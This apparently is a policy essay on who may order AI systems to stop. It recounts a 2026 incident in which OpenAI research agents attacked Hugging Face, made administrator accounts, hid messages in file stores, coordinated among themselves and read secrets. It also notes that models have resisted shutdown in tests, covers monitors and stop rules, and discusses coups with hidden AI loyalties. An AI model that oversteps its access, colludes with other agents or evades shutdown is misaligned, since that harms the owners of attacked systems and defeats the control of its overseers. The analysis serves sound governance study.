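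Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with other developers' commercial AI models, but automatic safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The attacking agents ran without the usual safeguards. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used an open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

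The outside investigation can't show who at OpenAI made which decision, because OpenAI set its scope and left out the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the researchers say they noted anything important that it removed. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their findings on the agents' behaviour are better supported than OpenAI's account of its decisions, because nobody outside the company has checked that account in the same way.

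### The pauses and the new stop rule

OpenAI's systems remained unsafe after it stopped the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July, but four days later it found and shut down another version. Withdrawing a model's authority requires a complete list of its copies, which OpenAI evidently did not have at the start.

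The company then paused work that had not caused the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In these accounts, OpenAI attributes the decisions to the company and does not name the person who made them.

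OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, a model that had taken no part in the attack. It announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, the highest level in its safety framework, and told the White House that it would delay the release. A White House official called the notice voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so the pause did not depend on a government order like the one Anthropic had received in June.

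OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. Automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They are therefore expected to pause it even if they are still unsure, whereas on 27 June staff had let the test continue.

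A newer tool makes the stop itself faster. OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. If both measures had existed on 19 July, and the alert had received the highest priority, the latest time for the stop would have been:

**12:03 + 30 min + 35 s ≈ 12:34**

That is more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The calculation assumes that the three teams answer the page and follow the rule. OpenAI has not said publicly which team's decision stands if they disagree, or who takes over if one does not answer. An hour or so would also be too long for the hypothetical agent that deletes 20 databases a minute.

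For Astra in public use, OpenAI relies on automatic monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that they will sometimes halt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the company may then ask the user to review the action and decide whether to continue. The user knows what the task is for, but may be the least able to judge whether the model is misbehaving. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task simply stops.

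OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Monitoring did not prevent another failure on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. In November the company wrote that it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

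### What the safety frameworks say about authority

The largest developers publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they require. These are mainly rules for approving a model before release, so they are less precise about stopping one.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. No second person has to agree before the company goes ahead, but the board can reverse the decision, so this is single-point command with review above it. Under an urgent procedure for risks that develop quickly, the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leaders. The framework does not give an on-call engineer a clear right to halt a run.

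The framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, the company paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements and allowed some other work to continue. This partial pause can satisfy the rule if the new requirements count as adequate safeguards, but OpenAI both wrote them and judged whether it had met them. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection.

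OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the April 2025 version remains the latest public one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than requiring the group's approval.

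The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company says the team still exists. If the report is right, the people who can stop a model may have lost some of the specialists who would tell them when to do so.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to requiring a second approver. In the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before deployment, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of the board. Anthropic also promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for pausing training and for restricting access to a deployed model in an emergency. Of the three frameworks' commitments,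 this one dealt most directly with a model already running.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control it. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to pause would therefore depend partly on rivals' progress, which Anthropic's safety staff can't observe directly.

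The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies instead of one named executive. Staff must present a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, they must also present one before large-scale use inside the company. The framework covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down, but it doesn't name the person who would order the shutdown.

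Some of these promises have legal force. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI offers its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. Its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law, so a promise found only there would probably be harder to enforce.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies will keep pausing voluntarily. OpenAI says that its pauses put it at a disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, but says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders now want common limits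 on capability, which a developer could exceed only after proving that its safeguards were sufficient. They do not say who would enforce the limits. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its preferred measure, which tests how well a model predicts text.

### Boards and outside auditors

A board of directors can be a check on a chief executive who refuses to stop a model, but OpenAI's history is a reason to be cautious about relying on one. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this without the investors' consent.

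Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return with a mostly new board.

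In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI's directors had formal authority over the company, but its employees and Microsoft had much of the real authority because the company could not continue without its staff and Microsoft's computers. A law firm's later review found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety.

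A board might find it easier to enforce an order to stop one model than the removal of its chief executive, because the order would threaten employees much less. The board would still need engineers to carry out the order, and a chief executive who opposed it could appeal to staff and investors, as Altman's supporters did. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 do not show whether a board could overcome such opposition, because the company's leaders supported them.

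OpenAI's board now has a Safety and Security Committee with somewhat clearer powers. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds allowed the release. That power might not cover a research model during a test, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said it was briefing the committee regularly after the attack, but its public statements do not show that the committee ordered a stop.

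On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor for each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

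A board committee cannot meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff, but it can require drills and decide beforehand who may stop a model, then review whether a restart was justified. An auditor could check those decisions, but would need more independence than the METR and Redwood researchers had. An auditor who cannot examine the company's response will not find out why an on-call team let a test continue.

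### Whose instructions a model should follow

AI companies also give their models rules about whose instructions take priority. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, put the company's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Text in a web page or a tool's output had no authority of its own. This matters for stopping a model because an attacker may send it a message while posing as an administrator.

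OpenAI also told its models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. If a model worked autonomously, its agreed task had to include a time at which it would stop unless someone approved more work. Unlike the 1945 order to General Spaatz, this advance authorisation has an expiry date, so it ends even if the supervisor disappears.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, the foundation of which is faithfulness to human intent. Under the new text, models should understand what people want instead of following instructions literally, while remaining under human oversight. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect these changes.

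Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic first among those who may instruct the model, followed by the businesses that build on Claude and then users. On safety questions, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, rather than any individual employee. Claude may object to an order to stop, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist it.

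The constitution also covers cases where the chain of authority is compromised, such as when someone steals the model's weights or an employee trains it without permission, perhaps to help a small group seize power. If Claude has strong evidence of this, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not lie, sabotage systems, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

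Anthropic prefers passivity because a model may be mistaken or deceived about who is in charge. A model that wrongly stops helping does limited damage in most settings, but one that wrongly fights its operators could do a great deal. Anthropic accepts that this rule will sometimes prevent Claude from resisting when resistance would be right. Attackers might also exploit the rule by using a forged story about stolen weights to persuade Claude to abandon a hospital or military unit that depends on it.

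Recognising legitimate authority can be difficult even for people. For five days in November 2023, most OpenAI employees rejected the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive, although the board was legally in charge. A model that received conflicting orders from the two sides would have had to decide which to follow based on whatever messages reached it.

The agents in the July attack followed instructions from one another, although none had authority over the others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments from a single coordinating agent. The agents developed their own commands for holding, vetoing and stopping work, and some joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so written instructions alone do not guarantee that they will stop. OpenAI built Control Room into the systems that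 run its models, so a stop order does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

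## One decision-maker or several

Some laws and company rules give one person the power to start or stop fast machines, while others give it to several people. An American President can order a nuclear launch alone, but a new autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three Pentagon officials. Relying on one person fails when that person is wrong or absent, and requiring several fails when too few respond or they cannot agree.

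### The case for one commander

The classic defence of giving command to one person is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70*, a March 1788 essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. Hamilton wanted one President because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" are more typical of one person than of a group, and weaken with each person added. A country could lose these advantages by having two leaders of equal rank, like Rome's consuls, or by requiring one leader to get a council's consent. A rule that a second official must approve a nuclear launch is a small-scale version of the consent requirement.

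Hamilton thought disagreement does less harm in a legislature than in an executive. Slow debate often improves a law, and opposition has to end once the vote is taken, but opponents within an executive can obstruct a measure from start to finish. He also observed that people who were consulted and disapproved tend to feel bound in honour to resist. If he was right, an official with a veto may keep using it to defend his earlier judgement.

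Hamilton considered the loss of responsibility one of the weightiest objections to dividing executive power among several people. New York's governor shared the power to appoint officials with a council. After a scandalous appointment, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nomination, and the public could not tell who was at fault. A log of each person's vote would prevent this confusion today, but three officials who approved a disastrous order could still share the blame, so that each felt less of it.

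American defenders of a single executive also rely on the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in a President. They conclude that everyone who uses that power must answer to him. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the ruling left almost nothing of a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that these officials "exercise the president's power, not their own" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution's text and long practice let Congress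 limit the grounds for dismissal.

*Slaughter* concerned dismissals, so it did not settle whether Congress may require a second official to agree to a particular order. But it does make such a requirement easier for a President to defeat, because Congress probably cannot stop him from replacing a second official who exercises executive power with someone more willing to agree. The vesting argument does not apply to a private company, whose directors can divide the power to stop a model among several people.

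Presidents have never been able to use all the control that unitary executive theory gives them, because nobody can supervise millions of employees. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could remove this limit by applying the President's preferences to decisions throughout the government. A defender of the theory might welcome the change, since voters would know whom to blame for every decision, but Rozenshtein sees it as an unprecedented concentration of power.

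### Six ways to lose a single commander's judgement

Error is the simplest danger with one decision-maker, because a mistake can take effect without anyone else noticing it. Incapacity is harder to detect, since a sick or confused commander may still be able to give orders. If the commander is lost, the system has no lawful direction until a successor takes over.

Someone who obtains a valid code by coercion can use it to give an unlawful order. In August 1991 Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday home in Crimea, cut off his communications and pressed him to approve a state of emergency or resign. He refused. If the plotters had needed only a password, they might have forced him to reveal it or taken it from an aide. If the rules had required approval from two people in different places, the plotters would have had to hold both people captive.

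Impersonation does not require access to the commander. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them computer-generated. Seeing several people gave the employee no protection, because the fraudsters controlled the call. A second approver helps only if staff contact her separately, using contact details they already have.

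**Capture** is the gradual diversion of an office's power to serve the ends of its holder or someone else. Writers on coups and critics of the single executive worry most about capture.

AI advice could make some of these dangers worse. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a future President to consult a dedicated AI system drawing on classified data from across the government. Such a system might tell the President what he wanted to hear. DiNapoli notes that, according to Justice Department lawyers, a President cannot delegate some acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. He asks whether the Constitution also requires the President to keep using independent judgement. If it does not, a President could sign every order personally while the system made the decisions in practice.

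### The arithmetic of three holders

Suppose that three people can authorise an action. Each is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In a separate calculation, all three are reachable, and each wrongly approves an unjustified action 1 per cent of the time, again independently. For a rule that any two must agree, the chance of reaching enough people is:

**(3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.972, or 97.2 per cent**

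The first term covers the three ways of reaching exactly two people, and the last covers reaching all three. Putting 0.01 in place of 0.9, and 0.99 in place of 0.1, gives the chance that at least two wrongly approve:

**(3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent**

| Rule | Enough people reachable | Wrongful action |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | about 2.97% |
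| Any two of three | 97.2% | about 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

On these assumptions, requiring two of three holders to agree is more likely to produce a decision than relying on a single holder, and about 34 times less likely to produce a wrongful action. If any one of the three can act alone, someone will almost certainly answer, but the risk of a wrongful action is nearly triple that of a single holder. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates wrongful actions, but more than a quarter of the time no lawful decision can be made.

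A system might need two people to start it but only one to stop it, because a wrongful start can cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent, whereas a mistaken stop may result only in some lost work. A restart should need the same two people as a start, or one person could immediately undo the other's stop.

The argument depends on what a mistaken stop costs. Suppose that a company's AI agents face 10 real emergencies and 100 false alarms a year. Each emergency that nobody stops costs $1 million. Anyone whom the company reaches will stop a real emergency, and each holder wrongly stops the system in 1 per cent of false alarms. If any one of three holders may stop it and a mistaken stop costs $1,000, the expected annual loss is:

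**(10 × 0.1% × $1 million) + (100 × 2.97% × $1,000) ≈ $13,000**

| Who can stop the system | Loss if a mistaken stop costs $1,000 | Loss if a mistaken stop costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | about $1 million | $2 million |
| Any two of three | about $280,000 | about $310,000 |
| Any one of three | about $13,000 | about $3 million |

In this example, letting any one person stop the system is by far the best rule if a mistaken stop does little harm, but the worst if it does as much harm as a missed emergency. In the latter case, the company should require two people to agree to a stop.

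### Shared screens, dangerous stops and slow colleagues

The benefit of a second approver comes from independence, which is hard to achieve when everyone looks at the same screen. Suppose that in one false alarm out of 1,000, the display is so convincing that everyone who sees it approves the action. Under the two-of-three rule, the chance of a wrongful action becomes:

**0.1% + (99.9% × 0.03%) ≈ 0.13%**

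That is more than four times the earlier figure, and adding approvers cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches has the same weakness. Giving approvers separate sources of information would help more than adding a fourth approver.

Approvers who consult the same AI adviser are not fully independent either. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 per cent of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned if AI insights pointed the other way. If three executives ask one model the same question, all three may repeat its mistake. For a presidential system, DiNapoli suggests several AI agents with separate data, so that a fact invented by one agent does not reach the others.

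Several holders may also be unavailable for the same reason. Three engineers in one city may all be asleep when an alert arrives at five on a Sunday morning, and a telephone network failure can cut off all three. Their absences are closer to independent, as the calculation requires, if they live in different time zones and use different means of contact.

If stopping an AI system is itself dangerous, as at a chemical plant or on a ship using its missile defences, making it easy to stop lets a mistaken, frightened or bribed person cause harm. Designers can let one person order a move to a safer mode, such as slower operation or manual approval, but require two people for a full shutdown. This works only if the system has a safer mode. A ship under attack by many fast missiles may not have one, so its captain may have to decide alone.

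The second approver also takes time. Return to the bill-paying agent, with the bank holding each payment for 30 seconds so that the harm comes at 40. Detection takes 2 seconds and cutting off access takes 1. Three supervisors would answer an alert after 20, 35 and 90 seconds. If any one may stop the agent, or if any two must agree, the times are:

**Any one: 2 + 20 + 1 = 23 s**

**Any two, alerted together: 2 + 35 + 1 = 38 s**

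**Any two, asked in turn: 2 + 20 + 35 + 1 = 58 s**

Alerting everyone at once lets the supervisors satisfy the two-person rule 2 seconds before the deadline. If the second supervisor waits for the first to finish, they miss it by 18 seconds.

Whether someone is reachable also depends on the intervention window. A person whom staff can reach within an hour 90 per cent of the time may answer within 30 seconds only half the time. If two of three such people must authorise a decision, the chance that at least two answer in time is 50 per cent, the same as with one holder. If each has a 40 per cent chance of answering in time, the chance that at least two do so is only 35 per cent. Multi-person authorisation therefore suits decisions made before a fast event, such as setting limits or approving a mission, better than decisions made during one.

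### Coups without human accomplices

Even a ruler with sole legal command has needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse an unlawful order, delay it or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. If machines that obeyed one leader replaced the soldiers and officials, the leader would no longer need their support.

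On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that various commanders refused orders during the crisis, which probably prevented something worse. The two-person rule for nuclear launch crews is a much weaker form of this protection.

Forethought describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power. Military systems might openly put one leader's orders above the law. A developer might give them a hidden loyalty that security tests miss and that takes effect later. Or a few people might keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack the state's weapons or build new ones. An attacker would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could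 keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought's main rule for military AI is that no one person should control enough of it to stage a coup. One way to do this is to divide the weapons among many officers, so that a general can use a large force only by persuading the people under him. If a coup needs 30 of a country's 100 autonomous units and no officer commands more than 10, a plotter who commands 10 would have to recruit at least two others.

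The alternative is to let a large force act together but require several people to approve its orders. Larger changes of objective would need more approvers, and the scheme might also include a court that can veto unlawful orders. Forethought also proposes training military AI to refuse illegal orders, buying it from several suppliers, and fitting an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. In its later article, Forethought adds limits on where weapons can operate and favours putting rules for autonomous weapons into statute instead of leaving them to the Pentagon's directive.

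In his essay, Hamilton warned that a group small enough for a clever leader to unite is more dangerous than one person, because its members combine their influence and the public watches each of them less closely. His example was the decemvirs, ten Roman magistrates who seized power together. This objection to group approval is strongest when the approvers share a party or owe their posts to the same leader. Choosing them from different institutions would weaken the objection, though in the United States, giving a judge or legislator a veto over military orders would face a constitutional challenge.

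Dividing the weapons has a different problem, which *The Law of Constitutional Capture* (Claus, 2025) identifies in governments that split executive power among several officials. Each official still commands a hierarchy and can build personal loyalty within it. Rivals who each control police or soldiers may race to seize power before someone else does. Forethought's cap on how much force each person controls reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because three commanders could still agree on a coup.

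Forethought concedes that some safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. A government at war may also drop the safeguards when it needs the weapons most. Forethought proposes preparing protections early that impose little burden, because leaders find it harder to justify removing them. It also expects that many would-be plotters will act only if an easy chance appears.

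The most dramatic scenarios depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the first report appeared, and on militaries that deploy it widely. Armed forces still rely on people to maintain, arm and move their weapons, and those people can refuse. The argument gets stronger as machines take over these tasks. A sensible limit would therefore be based on the force one person can use without human help, rather than the number of weapons formally under that person's command.

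The power to stop machines could also help someone seize control. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, points out that a dictatorship can keep every AI system under perfect human control, and that the logs, identity checks and kill switches that restrain machines are also useful for controlling people. He would never give a single authority control of these tools. He considers it insufficient to let any one of three officials stop a system if all three work for the same ministry.

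### Governments led by several people

Claus, a law professor at the University of San Diego, goes further and would abolish the post of chief executive. He argues that law works because officials expect one another to follow it, and that a single leader who can hire, fire and spend is well placed to change those expectations. Such a leader rewards loyalty and punishes independence until judges, legislators and civil servants follow the leader's wishes instead of the law and their institutions, though still in place, no longer check the leader's power.

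Claus cites research showing that dictatorships run by groups of officers end sooner than others, which suggests that tyranny is more stable under one person. His main example of a democracy without a chief executive is Switzerland. Its parliament elects a Federal Council of seven, who head separate departments but make all major decisions together. Christoph Blocher, a billionaire whose party had won the most votes, joined the council but had no way to dominate it. Parliament declined to re-elect him after one term.

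Claus uses this history to answer Hamilton on each point. Parliament held Blocher individually responsible even though he belonged to a group. A committee's energy depends less on one person's health and character than a single leader's does, and a committee can have rules for acting quickly when members are missing. According to Claus, the American founders were thinking of General Washington's quick decisions in battle and wrongly assumed that a national government needed the same speed.

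One long-lived national example is limited evidence, especially since Claus gives part of the credit to proportional representation, which keeps any party from controlling the Swiss parliament. Uruguay tried a nine-member executive council in 1952. Many Uruguayans blamed it for indecision during an economic crisis, and voters restored the presidency in 1966. Seven years later, President Juan María Bordaberry dissolved parliament with the army's support. Supporters of Hamilton's single executive and of Claus's plural one can therefore both cite Uruguay.

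The French Directory of 1795 is a harder case for Claus, who quotes Thomas Paine's praise of it. Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, one of its five directors, helped Napoleon Bonaparte overthrow it in 1799. Claus also proposes that courts disqualify election candidates who are in fact controlled by one leader. He believes would-be tyrants could not turn this rule against democrats, but a leader who had already captured the courts might well do so.

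Claus's argument applies better to deciding in advance what a machine may do than to having seven people vote on each missile interception, since he accepts that speed matters on a battlefield. A council could set the limits and review the results, while one duty officer acts within those limits. This would sacrifice little speed, and a captured officer would control less than a captured chief executive.

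### Permissions that outlive their giver

A person who delegates authority may die or lose office while that authority is still in use. Agency law, the rules on people who act for others, deals with this fairly simply when both sides are human. In American law, the death of the principal (the person who gave the authority) generally ends the agent's authority once the agent learns of it. Until then, the agent can continue in good faith.

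Authority given by a company or government does not end when the official who signed the document dies, because the institution still exists. President Kennedy, for example, inherited Eisenhower's nuclear instructions. This continuity is useful, but a successor may not know which permissions are in force.

A machine continues unless someone has designed its permission to lapse. Suppose that the bill-paying agent works for a woman who runs a business alone, with a limit of $2,000 an hour. She dies on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, 60 hours later. The agent could spend:

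**60 h × $2,000 = $120,000**

If her permission had expired every 24 hours unless she renewed it, the most it could have spent was $48,000. A shorter period would lower that maximum but require her to renew more often.

Absence becomes a problem again when permissions must be renewed. If a holder must renew a permission daily and is unreachable on 10 per cent of days, the system will stop on about 36 days a year. If any one of three people may renew it, the system will stop on about one day in 1,000, but one careless or disloyal person could keep it running indefinitely. If two of the three must agree, it will stop on about ten days a year, which may be acceptable for an office program and far too often for a hospital.

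An expiring permission is most dangerous when an enemy can cause it to expire. If a missile battery needed a fresh code every hour, an attacker could disable it by killing the officer who sends the code or jamming the radio. When the code doesn't arrive, the battery should instead switch to a more cautious mode, such as requiring the local crew to approve each shot. That would still slow the crew in an attack, so an hour is probably too short. A permission that never expires avoids this weakness but may remain in force after its purpose has ended.

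American emergency law shows how a temporary power can become permanent. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 continuing national emergencies, and notes that Congress's authorisation for military force after the attacks of September 2001 is still in effect. It has no end date. A national emergency lapses after a year, but the President can renew it without Congress, and Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the President can veto it.

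An expiry date restrains the holder of a power only if someone else must agree to renew it. Rome's dictators, whom Hamilton cited as proof that a republic sometimes needs one commander, traditionally served for no more than six months. Rome abandoned the limit in the first century BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

A permission can also end because circumstances have changed. Nguyen would require new authorisation whenever an AI system gets new tools, data, objectives or surroundings, or more freedom to act. This rule applies even to a change that occurs an hour after a routine renewal. The rule depends on someone noticing the change, so a fixed expiry date remains useful as a backup.

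### When two people claim command

Rules of succession depend on people agreeing about whether a vacancy exists. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 exploited this. While Gorbachev was cut off in Crimea, Vice President Gennady Yanayev announced that the President was too ill to work and that he himself was taking over. For about three days, Gorbachev had the better legal claim while the plotters controlled most of the usual channels for giving orders. The coup failed when parts of the army and security services refused to support it.

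When leadership is disputed, people consider what others are doing as well as the law. If Claus is right that officials follow the leader they expect others to follow, a colonel will try to find out what other colonels are doing before he acts. During OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, employees could talk to each other and change their minds. A machine normally just checks a code, so anyone with valid codes can command it, even if they stole the codes or have just lost office.

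Telling an AI system to obey the law does not settle whose orders it should follow. In South Korea, parliament voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after President Yoon declared it. The constitution required him to comply, but he did not announce that he would until more than three hours after the vote. During that time, a military AI system instructed to follow both the President and the law would have had conflicting directions. Forethought raises the same question about constitutional crises and leaves it open.

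While two people have a credible claim to authority, a temporary rule could require both to approve any new use of force and allow either to stop one. Existing permissions for self-defence would continue until they expire, so that the dispute does not leave the country defenceless. Rome's consuls reduced conflict by drawing lots to decide who governed the city and who commanded in the provinces. A modern government could similarly leave each local commander in charge of existing defences but bar anyone from combining them into a larger force.

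This rule gives an impostor a reason to invent a dispute, since a false claim could block a lawful commander. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by listing in advance who may make a claim and which court or legislature decides it. They would also have to set a deadline for the decision and say who commands if it is missed. Technicians must then be able to cancel the losing claimant's codes without his consent.
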